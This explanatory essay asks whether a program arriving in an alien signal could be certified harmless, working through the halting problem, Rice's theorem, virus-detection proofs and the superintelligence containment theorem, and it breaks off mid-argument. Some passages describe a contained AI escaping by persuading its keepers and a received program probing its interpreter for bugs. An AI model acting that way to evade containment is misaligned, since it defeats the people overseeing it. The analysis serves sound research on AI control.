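# Can a program received from aliens be certified harmless? The computability argument and the replies to it

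## How a message could contain a program, and what decontaminating it would mean

The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) is the attempt to find technological civilizations beyond Earth, mainly by scanning the sky with radio and optical telescopes for signals that nature would not produce. Nobody has found one yet, but astronomers have argued for decades about how to handle a signal if one arrives, and part of that argument concerns its content. The finders of a bare beacon would learn only that a transmitter exists. Other signals could carry pictures, text, numbers or a computer program. Whether the recipients of such a program could establish that it is harmless before they rely on it is a question for computer science as much as for astronomy.

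Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, argued that messages from space cannot be decontaminated with certainty, and that a recipient unwilling to take any risk would have to destroy a complex one. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops (the halting problem), and this theorem seems to support their conclusion. How much the theorem proves about a message from space depends on what sort of message arrives and on what "decontamination" means.

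The people who write SETI's rules have begun to consider the question. In *Beyond the Beacon*, Garrett (2026) distinguishes beacons from "information-rich" signals and lists, as a more speculative hazard of the latter, that someone might execute instructions nobody understands. Garrett led the group behind the 2026 update of the field's Declaration of Principles, which asks discoverers to record any content and share the underlying data openly. Even without such sharing, any well-equipped observatory could record a confirmed signal. Many people would soon have copies of any program it contained, and nobody could recall those copies.

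### Content to read and content to run

Static content means numbers, text or images that a recipient can read without running anything the sender wrote. Pictures are the easiest case. In *Communicating With Aliens* (2021), the communication engineer Brian McConnell explains that a digitized image is an array of numbers. To recover it, the recipient has to guess how many bits stand for one pixel, which end of each number comes first, and the length of one side of the picture. A computer can try all the combinations quickly. Static content, such as a threat or the recipe for a pathogen, can still do damage, but only through readers who understand it and act on it.

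An executable message consists, wholly or in part, of a program written by the sender. This program, called the received program, takes effect only if the recipient chooses to run it.

Needing a computer to decode a message does not by itself mean that the message contains a program. In May 2023 a European spacecraft near Mars transmitted a mock alien message for the art project A Sign in Space. According to ESA's *Alien signal decoded* (2024), about 5,000 volunteers extracted the message from the raw radio data in ten days. Decoding it took far longer, and was done by a father and daughter, Ken and Keli Chaffin, who ran simulations for days. The solver's own account, published by the amateur organisation SETI League, describes a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change step by step under a fixed rule. The hidden picture, a diagram of amino acids, appears after 6,625 steps and stays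 visible for a single step. All the computing took place in a simulator that the solvers wrote themselves, with the sender's bits as its starting pattern.

Still, whether a message is static depends partly on the software the recipient opens it with, because the same bits can be inert in one program and active in another. Hippke and Learned point out that TeX, a system for typesetting mathematics, is a full programming language, so a document written in it is also code.

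### How a sender could teach a programming language

A program is useless to a recipient who does not know the language. McConnell (2021), in *All Your Base Are Belong To Us!*, describes how a sender could get round this with a primer, a stretch of uncoded text that introduces one symbol at a time by example. Suppose the recipient already knows the signs for numbers and for equality, and finds these lines:

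1 ? 1 = 2  
1 ? 2 = 3  
2 ? 2 = 4  
4 ? 0 = 4

The unknown sign must mean addition. The third line alone would also fit multiplication, but the first rules that out. Similar puzzles can introduce the rest of a small vocabulary:

- the other operations of arithmetic, including the remainder after division;
- comparisons (equal, greater than, less than);
- branching, which means doing one thing if a condition holds and another if it does not;
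- reading from and writing to numbered or named places in memory;
- brackets, to show which symbols belong together;
- a way to define a function, that is, to give a name to a series of steps and use it again.

Functions let the sender build upwards. McConnell's example is the sine, which a sender can define from basic arithmetic through the series

$$\sin x = x - \frac{x^3}{3!} + \frac{x^5}{5!} - \frac{x^7}{7!} + \cdots$$

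After that, one symbol stands for the whole calculation, and longer definitions can use it.

Using this vocabulary, the recipient writes an interpreter, which is software that reads each instruction in the received program, carries it out (by adding two numbers, say, or storing a result), and moves on to the next. The program's language is not tied to particular hardware, much as a Python program can run on machines with very different processors. A sender could instead describe a computer in terms of logic gates, which would fix the meaning of each operation more exactly. The recipient would not have to build that computer, because an ordinary modern machine could emulate it, as Turchin notes in *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI*.

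The small vocabulary above is enough to make a language Turing-complete, meaning that it can express every computation that any computer could perform, given enough time and memory. The essential features are branching, the ability to repeat steps without a fixed limit (a function that can call itself is enough), and memory that can grow as needed. This takes very few commands. Turchin mentions a six-command Turing machine, the simple abstract computer that the property is named after, and a variant with four commands.

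This lets the sender teach a few dozen symbols and then transmit programs of any complexity. But the recipient can know what every symbol means without understanding what a million of them do together. McConnell compares this to running an image viewer without knowing how image compression works. Even if the recipient wrote the short interpreter and checked every line of it, they may still have no idea what the received program is for.

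Paul Fitzpatrick, then a researcher at MIT, worked out a complete design of this kind, called CosmicOS. It is a stream of four symbols, which stand for zero, one, an opening bracket and a closing bracket. It begins by counting, with runs of ones that grow by one each time. It then gives the first six primes, as runs of 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 ones, and the first four squares, as runs of 1, 4, 9 and 16. The main part of the message is a series of statements that all evaluate to "true", so a reader who has guessed a symbol's meaning wrongly should notice when a later statement comes out false. Fitzpatrick introduces a core set of operators by example alone, and most later concepts by both examples and a definition in terms of earlier ones.

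The lessons in a newer version, CosmicOS's *Coding for contact*, pass through conditionals and lists to a model of a Turing machine and simulated logic gates. The earlier version goes as far as a minimal interpreter for Java programs and a tiny game that runs on it. All this takes 272,615 symbols, or about 25 kilobytes once compressed. Fitzpatrick warns of bugs and rough edges, and no reader without a human education has tried it. It is still a convincing demonstration that a short, self-contained text can lead from counting to running software.

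### Why a sender might bother

McConnell's first reason is reliability. Even between the nearest stars, a question and its answer take more than eight years, so a recipient who misses part of the message cannot ask for it again. A sensible sender will use error-correcting codes, which add redundancy so that the recipient can repair damaged stretches, and will probably compress the data to fit more into the channel. Either step makes the data look like random digits to anyone who lacks the decoding procedure, which McConnell thinks would be close to impossible to guess. The obvious remedy is to include the procedure in the message, as a function that takes a block of encoded data and returns the repaired and expanded original.

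Robert Carrigan, a physicist at Fermilab, had made a similar point in 2003, according to a Space.com report now available as NBC News Clone's *Keeping watch for interstellar viruses*. He thought a long message would almost certainly use compression and would therefore have to contain its own decoding algorithms. If so, we might be unable to open even a library of harmless pictures without running some of the sender's code or working out for ourselves what that code does.

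Programs are also a compact way to describe things that change. McConnell imagines a sender showing how the bodies of a planetary system move. The program adds up the gravitational pulls on each body, moves everything forward by a small step of time, and repeats. It might take tens of kilobytes, plus about 50 bytes for each body's starting position and velocity, so a thousand bodies would fit in under 100 kilobytes. A plain table of the same positions, at eight bytes per coordinate, would need 24 kilobytes for every moment it listed. A table of five moments would be larger than the program, which can compute as many moments as the recipient wants. In CosmicOS's *Reboot* (2014), Fitzpatrick states a more ambitious goal, which is to use simulations to describe enough of a world for rich communication to become possible.

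A program could also converse with its recipients. Because it runs on their own computer, it can respond at once, without waiting for signals to travel between the stars. McConnell places a message that is itself an intelligence at the far end of this range. Garrett likens the idea to a large language model built by another civilization, and says in *Pluribus and the Alien Trojan Horse* (Cooper 2026) that such a gift could give us great insight into the senders' world.

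These cases require very different amounts of trust. A decompression routine is short and does one thing, and a competent programmer could study it and write a replacement. An artificial intelligence would be large, its behaviour would depend on everything anyone said to it, and it would be worth running mainly because nobody could work out its answers beforehand.

### Infection and invitation

The worry about harmful programs from space goes back at least to 1961 and the BBC television series *A for Andromeda*. As Cooper recounts the story, scientists follow the instructions in a radio message and build a computer, which then tries to take over humanity. Those scientists chose to build the machine, whereas Carrigan worried that code from a signal could infect computers whose owners never agreed to run it. He first presented this concern at a bioastronomy conference in 2002, when millions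 of home computers were processing telescope data for SETI@home. In *The Ultimate Hacker* (2004), he argued that signals might contain harmful information and suggested ways to decontaminate them. Carrigan does not seem to have started from computability. The 2004 abstract does not mention it, and the paper's nine references are to works on astronomy, SETI and the handling of samples from space. In a second paper in 2006, as quoted in Centauri Dreams' *The Ultimate SETI Signal* (2006), Carrigan wrote that a message could easily be so large that its underlying intent would not be apparent.

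The standard reply is that the senders cannot know our machines. Marcus Leech, a computer security specialist, estimated the odds of a successful attack in 2005 (Leech, in *Testing the SETI-Hacker Hypothesis*). He assumed, among other concessions, that the attackers know we use binary and eight-bit bytes. They try a buffer overrun, in which incoming data spill out of the memory set aside for them and overwrite the address of the next instruction, so that the computer begins to execute the data. The attackers would have to guess the right memory layout, at odds of about 1 in 10^8, and the right address, at about 1 in 10^9. The spilled data would also have to form a working virus of some 800 bytes for an unknown processor, and Leech guessed that perhaps 10^9 of 10^2000 possible sequences would do. That gives odds of about 1 in 10^2008 per attempt. Leech rounded up the number of sequences; 800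 bytes allow about 10^1927, which makes the odds 1 in 10^1935, still negligible. Shostak (2018), in *Scientists say space aliens could hack our planet*, added that senders more than 40 light-years away could not know that we have personal computers, and that those more than 80 light-years away could not know that we have computers at all. He also noted that SETI receivers average what they pick up over seconds or minutes, which would garble any message.

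Averaging offers protection only until somebody notices the signal. After that, Garrett expects observatories everywhere to turn to the source and look for finer structure. Leech's argument is much stronger, and it looks decisive against infection without consent. But his enormous number reflects the senders' ignorance of our hardware, which doesn't matter if they send an executable message with a primer. The recipient then builds an interpreter to the senders' description, so the senders don't have to guess our memory layouts, addresses or instruction sets. If the interpreter is correct, the program runs. A Centauri Dreams reader noted in a 2006 comment that a virus has to exploit a flaw in some particular computer, whereas an interstellar "Trojan horse" could come with a description of the computer it needs.

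The compatibility objection is still partly right. A program in an alien language contains no instructions for our processors, so inside an interpreter it can at first only calculate and use whatever inputs and outputs the recipient has connected. For it to break out through a bug in the interpreter, its senders would have had to prepare for software they had never seen. But Leech's odds do not apply directly, because they assume an attacker who never learns whether an attempt worked. A program that is already running could learn from each attempt and try again within microseconds, at least if the interpreter lets it see any trace of the result.

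Shostak also expects a real message to be about as intelligible to us as a digital television signal would have been to Marconi, and this doubt applies to invited programs as well. If he is right, nobody will ever run a received program, so nobody needs to certify one. McConnell answers that a sender who wants to reach strangers will design the message for them.

### Three jobs under one word

Carrigan borrowed "decontamination" from biology, where it covers several procedures. SETI League's *Computer Security Expert Rejects Hacker Hypothesis* (2005) reports that he wanted something like the process used for the first Moon rocks in 1969. In the Space.com report, he talks about finding ways to "denature" signals and also says that the receiver needs virus protection. A quarantine, a sterilizer and a virus scanner do different things, so it matters which of them someone is calling impossible.

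Detecting harm means finding anything dangerous in the program. Virus scanners do this by looking for known patterns, and an analyst can do it by running the program on an isolated machine and watching what happens. One proven act of sabotage is enough to condemn a program, but finding none doesn't prove that the program is harmless. Quarantine makes sense for microbes because symptoms usually appear within a limited time. A program can behave perfectly through any trial period and then do harm on a certain date, or when it receives an input that the testers never thought of.

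Disabling harm means changing the program, or the conditions under which it runs, so that the harm cannot happen. Heat kills a microbe whether or not anyone has identified it. Similarly, a recipient could remove part of a received program, or run it on a machine with nothing connected, without learning whether it was dangerous. But the treatment may also remove whatever made the program worth having. Hippke and Learned remark that running an alien intelligence would have no benefit if nobody talked to it.

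To certify a program is to establish, before relying on it, that it has some stated property, in this case that it never causes a stated kind of harm. This is the most demanding of the three, because the claim covers every input and every moment of the run, including those nobody has tested. It also requires an exact definition of harm. A recipient might want a verdict only on the program that has arrived, in which case "we could not establish it" is an acceptable answer and means that the program stays switched off. Or the recipient might want a general procedure that gives the correct verdict, yes or no, on any program that could ever arrive, which is the kind of procedure that the impossibility theorems of computer science are about.

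## Why no algorithm can sort all programs into harmful and harmless

An algorithm is a fixed procedure that a computer could follow. A yes-or-no question about all programs is decidable if a single algorithm always finishes and answers it correctly for every program. Otherwise, it is undecidable. Finishing matters because a checker that never produces an answer for a program can't help a recipient decide whether to run it.

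A proof about harm requires an exact definition to stand in for it. The simplest is to call a program harmful if it ever produces a forbidden output, such as a certain command written to a channel that leads outside the machine. Whether this captures what people fear is a separate question. The proofs also assume a computer with unlimited memory, which no real computer has.

### The halting problem

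Some programs eventually stop and others run forever. Running a program and waiting cannot always show which kind it is. As the computer scientist David Evans points out in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (2017), a program still running after a million steps may stop at step 1,000,001, and the same is true of any other limit.

A cleverer observer could watch for repetition. A machine's configuration is everything in its memory plus its place in the program. If the machine ever returns to an earlier configuration, it will do what it did before and keep repeating forever, so the observer can report that it never stops. But some programs run forever without ever returning to an earlier configuration. One of Evans's examples writes a 0, moves to the next empty memory cell, and does the same again. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*,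 attribute the whole difficulty to programs of this kind, since an observer who waits long enough will recognise every program that stops and every program stuck in a repeating loop.

Even a short program can be hard to judge. A number is perfect if it equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 does. In the lecture *Important Undecidable Problems*, Evans gives a few lines of code that test 3, 5, 7 and so on, and stop at the first perfect number. The program stops only if an odd perfect number exists, and at the time of the lecture a search up to 10^300 had found none. An algorithm that could tell which programs stop would settle this question, and many others in mathematics, by examining a few lines of code. That makes such an algorithm seem unlikely, but it doesn't prove that none exists.

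The proof starts by supposing that somebody has one. Call it HALTS. It takes the text of a program P and an input x, and after a finite time it returns "yes" if P would stop on x and "no" if P would run forever. Since the text of a program is only a string of symbols, it can serve as input to a program, including the program itself, much as a word-counting program can count the words in its own code. Now use HALTS to build another program, CONTRARY, which takes the text of any program P and does the following:

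1. Compute HALTS(P, P), which gives the answer to whether P would stop if it received its own text as input.
2. If the answer is "yes", loop forever.
3. If the answer is "no", stop.

If HALTS exists, so does CONTRARY, because it is HALTS with a couple of lines added. When CONTRARY runs on its own text, step 1 always finishes, so what happens next depends on the answer HALTS gives. If HALTS returns "yes", meaning that CONTRARY stops on its own text, then CONTRARY loops forever. If HALTS returns "no", CONTRARY stops. HALTS is wrong either way, which contradicts the assumption that it is always right. So no algorithm solves the halting problem. The proof doesn't depend on how HALTS works, so it also applies to methods that nobody has thought of yet.

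Textbooks usually credit this proof to Alan Turing's paper of 1936. Hamkins and Nenu find that neither the halting problem nor the self-referential argument appears there. Stephen Kleene published the argument in 1952, and Martin Davis named the problem in 1958. Turing (1936) instead proved, in *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, that no machine can determine whether an arbitrary machine ever prints a given symbol. The halting and printing problems are easy to translate into each other. Making a program print a special symbol just before it stops turns a question about stopping into one about printing. Making a program stop when it prints the symbol, and at no other time, does the reverse.

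Turing's version fits messages from space more closely. He proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will ever print a given symbol. Replacing "given symbol" with "forbidden output" shows that no algorithm can perfectly detect harmful programs.

### From stopping to harm

The application to malicious software goes back to Fred Cohen's *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984). Cohen imagined a detector D that correctly classifies every program as a virus or not a virus, and then a program that runs D on itself. The program infects other programs if D returns "not a virus" and infects nothing if D returns "virus", so D misclassifies it either way. The published version, *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987), keeps the same argument, which also works with a forbidden output in place of infection.

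Cohen's program has to contain the detector that it defeats. Senders on another planet could hardly know which detector the recipients will use, so a received program of this sort is not a realistic threat. The theorem still holds because it concerns all possible programs, but Cohen's example leaves open whether the difficulty is limited to programs written to defeat a detector. Evans's proof, which uses the halting problem, gives a better idea of how widespread the difficulty is.

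Evans uses a reduction, a proof that one problem is unsolvable because a solution to it would also solve another problem already known to be unsolvable. Suppose that HARMFUL is a perfect harm detector. Take any program P, and write a new program that consists of two instructions:

*run P; then produce the forbidden output.*

The new program reaches its last instruction only if P stops. So it seems we could find out whether P stops by giving the new program's text to HARMFUL, without running anything. But this would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so HARMFUL cannot exist.

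Evans notices a gap in this argument. P might itself produce the forbidden output and then run forever. HARMFUL would correctly return "yes" for the combined program, but the conclusion that P stops would be false. Unless the gap is closed, the argument does not reach a contradiction, and a perfect detector might still exist.

The repair is to take away P's own ability to do harm without changing whether it stops. Evans's subject is viruses, so the harmful act is writing to files, and the solution is to send everything P writes to a shadow copy of the file system, which is destroyed when P finishes. It would not be enough to delete the instructions that write to files. P may later read back what it wrote, and stop or carry on depending on what it finds. With a shadow copy P finds exactly what it would have found otherwise. The same wrapper works for any forbidden output, so long as it records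 the output somewhere harmless and lets P continue. If the wrapped program is S(P), then

$$P \text{ stops} \iff \text{HARMFUL}\big(S(P);\ \text{forbidden output}\big) = \text{yes}.$$

| Behaviour of P | "P, then harm" | "Wrapped P, then harm" |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | harmful | harmful |
| Runs forever, does no harm | harmless | harmless |
| Runs forever, does harm on the way | harmful | harmless |

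Only the right-hand column matches whether P stops. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) uses the same construction with an instruction called HarmHumans(). The paper gets this match by assuming that the program that runs first is a Turing machine and that a Turing machine has no contact with the outside world.

Now let P be the search for an odd perfect number. The combined program is harmful if such a number exists and harmless if none does. It contains no copy of any detector, and a student could explain every line. A detector that was right about all programs would still have to determine whether an odd perfect number exists.

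In a review of the field, Selcuk, Orhan and Batur list related questions about malicious software that are also undecidable: whether a program unpacks and runs concealed code, whether it matches a given template of malicious behaviour, and whether it contains behaviour that starts only after a trigger.

### Rice's theorem

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, showed that hardly any definition of harm based on what a program computes, however refined, would avoid the problem. Rice's theorem, in its usual modern form, is that every non-trivial property of what programs compute is undecidable.

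What a program computes is the relation between its inputs and outputs, including any inputs for which it never finishes and so has no output. A property depends only on what is computed if any two programs with the same outputs for the same inputs either both have it or both lack it. *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) uses the standard term "extensional" for such properties. "Returns 7 when given 0" is extensional, but "is under a thousand lines long" is not, since a programmer can add idle lines to a program without changing its outputs.

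A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. "Computes something that a computer can compute" is a trivial property because every program has it, so an algorithm that always answers "yes" is never wrong about it.

The proof is another reduction, and the version in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) takes only a few lines. Let NEVER be a program that runs forever on every input, and suppose first that NEVER lacks the property in question. Because the property is non-trivial, some other program Q has it. Given any program P and input w, build a program M that does the following with its own input y:

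1. Run P on w, and ignore the result.
2. Run Q on y, and return the result.

If P stops on w, M always gets to step 2 and computes the same thing as Q, so it has the property. If P runs forever on w, M never returns anything, just like NEVER, so it lacks the property. An algorithm that could decide the property could therefore determine whether P stops on w by checking M. No algorithm can do that for every P and w.

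If NEVER has the property, we choose a Q that lacks it. M then has the property exactly when P does *not* stop, so we could still use a decider to determine whether P stops.

Runaway programs cause much of the difficulty, but Rice proved that it remains even if every program is guaranteed to finish, at least for questions about the whole set of values that a program can return. For example, given any program P, let G be a program that takes a number n, runs P for n steps, and returns 1 if P has stopped by then and 0 if it hasn't. G finishes for every n, and it returns 1 for some n if and only if P eventually stops. So if 1 is the forbidden output, no algorithm can tell for every such G whether it is harmful. Anyone can check a single value of n by running G on it.

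The theorem does not apply to properties of the code itself or of the way it runs. Many of these are easy to check:

- the length of the program, by counting;
- whether a certain phrase occurs in its text, by searching;
- whether it stops within 1,000 steps on a given input, by running it for 1,000 steps.

Lecture notes from Harvey Mudd College add a less obvious method, for deciding whether a Turing machine ever uses more than 500 cells of its tape on a given input. A machine that stays within 500 cells has only finitely many configurations, so any machine run for long enough must use a 501st cell, stop, or repeat a configuration, and any of these settles the question.

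Checks on a program's text are easy because they ignore its behaviour, but this also limits what they can establish. Cohen's sample virus marks the files it infects with the line 1234567, so a scanner can find the virus by looking for that line. If the virus's author changes the mark to 123456, the virus works as before but the scanner misses it.

Properties outside the scope of Rice's theorem can still be undecidable for other reasons. Whether a program ever reaches its last line is a question about the code, and it is undecidable because an arbitrary program P can come before that line. A program could also do something harmful halfway through its run and then return an innocent result. Strictly speaking, Rice's theorem does not cover this case, because the harmful act is not part of the final output, but Evans's reduction covers it directly. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*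 (2026) extends a relative of Rice's theorem to observable behaviour in general, including operations during a run. Short summaries tend to skip these distinctions. A course text from the University of Illinois, for example, extends the theorem to any non-trivial question about other programs, which taken literally would include how many lines a program has, even though an algorithm can count them.

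### Confirming harm and confirming harmlessness

Some undecidable questions are semi-decidable, meaning that some procedure confirms every "yes" case in finite time but may run forever on "no" cases. Whether a program is harmful, in the sense that it ever produces a forbidden output, is one such question. An observer can simulate the program and watch its output. If the forbidden output appears, it does so after a finite number of steps, and the observer can then report that the program is harmful.

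If the program accepts inputs, the observer lists all possible inputs in order of length and works in rounds: one step on the first input, then two steps on each of the first two, then three steps on each of the first three, and so on. The observer works in rounds because the program may run forever on one input, and the observer would then never reach the others. Every input eventually gets as many steps as it needs, so if any input leads to a forbidden output, the observer will find it.

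Harmlessness is not semi-decidable. If a procedure could confirm every harmless program and never confirm a harmful one, alternating its steps with those of the procedure for harm would eventually classify any program, since every program is either harmful or harmless. The two procedures would together make a perfect detector, which is impossible.

The logical form of the two claims also shows the difference. Let F(P, x, t) stand for "program P, on input x, produces the forbidden output at step t", which anyone can check by running P for t steps. Then

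$$P \text{ is harmful} \iff \exists x\, \exists t\; F(P,x,t)$$

$$P \text{ is harmless} \iff \forall x\, \forall t\; \neg F(P,x,t)$$

A single input and time at which a program does harm is enough to show that it is harmful, but the claim that it is harmless covers infinitely many pairs of input and time. Logicians call "there is" claims Σ₁ and "for all" claims Π₁, which explains the title of *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026).

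An observer can still confirm that some programs are harmless. A program that takes no input is known to be harmless once it has stopped or entered a repeating loop without producing the forbidden output. But no method can do this for *all* harmless programs. This is awkward for a recipient, who can rely on waiting to reveal a harmful program but not to confirm a harmless one.

### Whether it helps to run the program

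These theorems rule out every algorithm for correctly sorting all programs into harmful and harmless, including a trial run of fixed length. Such a trial is an algorithm that runs the program for n steps and reports "harmless" if nothing bad has happened, so it misses any harm that comes after step n. People often sum up the theorems by saying that nobody can tell what a program will do without running it, which misleadingly suggests that running it would settle the matter.

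Cohen drew the same conclusion about viruses, finding that their detection is undecidable by behaviour as well as by appearance. He observed that a compiler, which translates code into a form that a machine can run, may be used to compile a new version of itself. By Cohen's definition it then acts as a virus, since it modifies another program to include an evolved copy of itself. Whether this happens depends on the text that the compiler receives, so detecting the behaviour requires recognising the texts that trigger it, which is detection by appearance.

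*On the information carried by programs about the objects they compute* (Hoyrup and Rojas, 2014) compares a machine that receives the text of a program with one that receives only the values of the function it computes, one after another. Established theorems show that the text gives no advantage in deciding properties of that function. Hoyrup and Rojas write that a machine that has the program p "cannot do better than just running p".

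This means that reading a program's text and running it are equally limited, so it doesn't support the popular summary. For programs that always finish, for instance, if a general method can decide a property of their outputs from the text, then finitely many outputs are enough to settle it, as with "returns 7 when given 0". No finite number of outputs can establish "never returns 7", so neither a machine that reads the text nor one that runs the program can decide it.

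The text of such a program is slightly more useful than its outputs alone when the task is to confirm a property rather than decide it. Hoyrup and Rojas show that the extra information in the text amounts to an upper limit on the length of the shortest program for the function. Someone who has a 500-character program knows that 500 characters are enough, but someone who sees only the outputs can never learn this, because any finite list of outputs could be the start of a function that needs a longer program.

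Reading an individual program's code can reveal far more than running it. For example, a program might count upwards forever and contain no instruction to output anything. Its memory never returns to an earlier state, so watching it for any finite time can't rule out later output, but anyone who reads the code can see that it will never print anything. Running a program is a good way to catch harm that happens early and under ordinary conditions, but the theorems provide no reason to prefer it to analysis for certifying that a program is harmless.

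### The exact result

For any Turing-complete language and any forbidden output that its programs can produce, no algorithm can finish on every program and always report correctly whether the program ever produces that output.

Any real detector must therefore fail on some programs. If it always answers, Evans notes, it must sometimes condemn a harmless program (a false positive) or pass a harmful one (a false negative). It can avoid false negatives by condemning every program, or false positives by condemning none. It can also answer "I can't tell" in some cases. According to the Illinois course text, programs that can answer this way already solve the halting problem for most of the programs people give them.

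A detector that always answers "harmful" or "harmless" will be wrong about infinitely many programs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, its makers could add a list of corrections and have a perfect detector, which the theorem rules out. But the theorem does not establish how common the errors are among programs that anyone would want to run, or whether the detector would be wrong about a program received from space.

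The undecidability result also doesn't identify any program that can't be proved harmless. Rice wrote in 1953, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." Cohen likewise wrote that a suitable scheme can detect any particular virus, although a suitable virus can evade any particular scheme. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* treats the idea that undecidability rules out proving a given program safe as a plain misunderstanding.

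The theorem is that for every algorithm, there is some program that it misjudges or never judges. The misunderstanding comes from swapping the order of "every algorithm" and "some program", which gives the much stronger claim that there is some program that every algorithm misjudges or never judges. That claim is false because one algorithm can always answer "harmful" and another can always answer "harmless". For any program, one of them is right, even if nobody knows which.

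## The case that no received program can be certified

No single author has made the whole argument that a received program can never be certified harmless. Hippke and Learned supply the idea that reading a message may mean running it. The theorems come from computer science, and a reader's comment on a security blog briefly connects them to that idea.

### How reading turns into running

Hippke and Learned begin with messages that people can study on paper. One example is the SETI Decrypt Challenge, a puzzle of 1,902,341 bits that stand for the black and white points of an image. Once somebody has printed the image, no hidden virus can do anything, and any harm has to come from what the message means. They then argue that a long and complex message is different:

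1. Nobody could reasonably print and examine large diagrams, equations and algorithms by hand. Even a single formula is hard to read as raw TeX code until a computer has typeset it.
2. TeX is Turing-complete, so a document written in it is a program and might contain a virus.
3. The senders may have compressed the message. The decompression algorithm is also code, and nobody could carry out its billions of steps by hand.
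4. The recipient's computer therefore has to execute alien code, which may be harmful.

The first step is mostly about convenience, since Hippke and Learned accept that people could in principle examine any message on paper. The second needs some adapting because aliens would not write in TeX, but recipients could learn an equally powerful language from a primer in the message. The third applies only if the recipients use the senders' decompressor rather than writing their own. Even so, the steps are plausible for a large message.

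Hippke and Learned state that the technical risks of anything beyond plain text and easily printable images are impossible to assess beforehand, but they don't derive this from a theorem, and their paper mentions neither the halting problem nor Rice's theorem. They therefore don't show that it is impossible to check the code before running it. Most of their argument is about isolation. They hold that even a well-isolated AI would eventually get out, because the people in charge of it are fallible and open to persuasion. This assumes a program that people talk to, so it has no obvious bearing on a decompressor, although decompression was one of the main reasons for running alien code.

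Research on ordinary computer security provides a better link between complex formats and undecidability. *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, by Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, treats the inputs that a program accepts as a language, and the code that handles them as a machine that recognises valid sentences. If the language is powerful enough, no general algorithm can establish that an input is valid in the sense the programmers intended. In most programming languages it is easy to check that a text is grammatical but hard to determine what it will do.

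Sassaman and colleagues' examples include SQL, the standard language for querying databases, which became Turing-complete when it gained recursive queries. Programmers therefore cannot filter out every harmful SQL query. They recommend accepting only a small, simple subset of the language, which a program can check completely. Their work supports the inference that no general check exists for a Turing-complete format, but only for recipients who accept the full format.

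### Who appeals to the halting problem

Press coverage made Hippke and Learned's paper sound closer to the computability argument. According to the news site Inverse, there is no way to know whether a message contains harmful code until a program runs it. The paper does not say that the code must be run to find out.

Clive Robinson makes the explicit appeal to computability in a reader comment on a post by the security expert Bruce Schneier (*Malware from Space*, 2018). Robinson divides the paper's abstract into two claims: that nobody can decontaminate a message with certainty, and that the remaining risk could threaten humanity's existence. He calls the first "provably right" and writes that, as with the halting problem, nobody can show whether a piece of code is malicious. He adds that all Turing machines are equivalent, so the senders would not need to know our hardware or operating systems.

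Robinson's wording is too strong, since an observer can catch some malicious programs in the act. His main point is that the second claim does not follow from the first. A machine cut off from its surroundings cannot directly harm anyone, so information would have to leave the machine and people would have to help. Robinson concludes that the real threat would be our own failings. Hippke and Learned also think that isolation would fail because of people, but the two sides disagree about whether this makes the message itself an existential threat.

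The halting problem also appears in the debate about *sending* messages to the stars. Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth*, claims to prove that the question of whether contact would benefit or harm humanity is undecidable. He imagines a machine that takes in all available evidence and either answers the question or remains undecided, and a second machine that halts if and only if the first one answers. Asking whether the second machine halts is a case of the halting problem, so he concludes that the original question is undecidable.

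Haqq-Misra's reduction runs in the wrong direction. A valid proof would show that an answer to the question about contact could be used to solve the halting problem for *every* program. He shows only that the question can be restated as one about whether a particular machine halts, and many such questions are easy. The same reasoning would make it undecidable whether 7 is prime, because someone can write a program that halts only if it is. He also says that detecting aliens could resolve the matter, which would be odd if the obstacle were a theorem. He may well be right that we lack the evidence to predict the effects of contact, but that is a separate problem from computability.

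Turchin, who has written at length about the danger of alien programs, uses Turing's work only to show that a sender could transmit a program, and does not claim that checking one is undecidable. He argues that we should not feel safe because a defender has to close every hole in a system's security, while an attacker needs only one. An earlier version of his article, *Risks of downloading alien AI via SETI search*, states that we can never be sure a seemingly valuable message hides no threat, but presents this as a reason for distrust, not as a theorem.

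### Harm and containment as a theorem

The most developed theorem about harmful programs in this debate is the one by Alfonseca and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021. It concerns superintelligent AI in general and does not discuss messages from space. The paper defines two functions of a program R and its input D:

$$\text{Harm}(R,D)=\text{TRUE} \iff \text{running } R \text{ on } D \text{ harms humans}$$

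$$\text{Control}(R,D)\ \text{allows the run} \iff \text{Harm}(R,D)=\text{FALSE}$$

The first theorem is that no algorithm computes Harm for every program and input. Its proof is the reduction from the halting problem described earlier. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, notes that the core of the argument goes back to Rice.

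The result about containment follows because Control must block every harmful run and allow every harmless one, so anyone who could compute Control could also compute Harm. This definition of containment is demanding. A machine that stays switched off harms nobody, but it does not count as contained, because its operators also block its harmless runs.

To apply the theorem to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that R can simulate any other program, that D can be any input such a program might receive, and that R's language includes at least one operation that harms humans. Then, even with R fixed, no algorithm can determine for every D whether R will do harm when given D. This adds to the argument about messages, because a received AI would also be a single program whose behaviour depended on what people told it.

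The assumption, however, makes the certification question easy to answer. A certificate has to cover every input. If R can run any program it is given, and such a program can call the harmful operation, then some input leads to harm. The recipients can prove this and refuse the certificate, even though predicting what R will do on each input is impossible.

Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that there are techniques for proving that programs behave correctly, but say these work only for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs. They think a superintelligence would fall outside those classes because it would be written in a Turing-complete language and take the state of the world as its input. This is a judgement about what a useful AI must be like and does not follow from the theorem.

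### The argument in full

Put together in their strongest form, these ideas give the following argument:

1. The recipients do not know who sent the program or why.
2. The sender chose the program, and may be hostile and far more capable than the recipients.
3. The program is in a Turing-complete language, and the recipients cannot use the message without running it.
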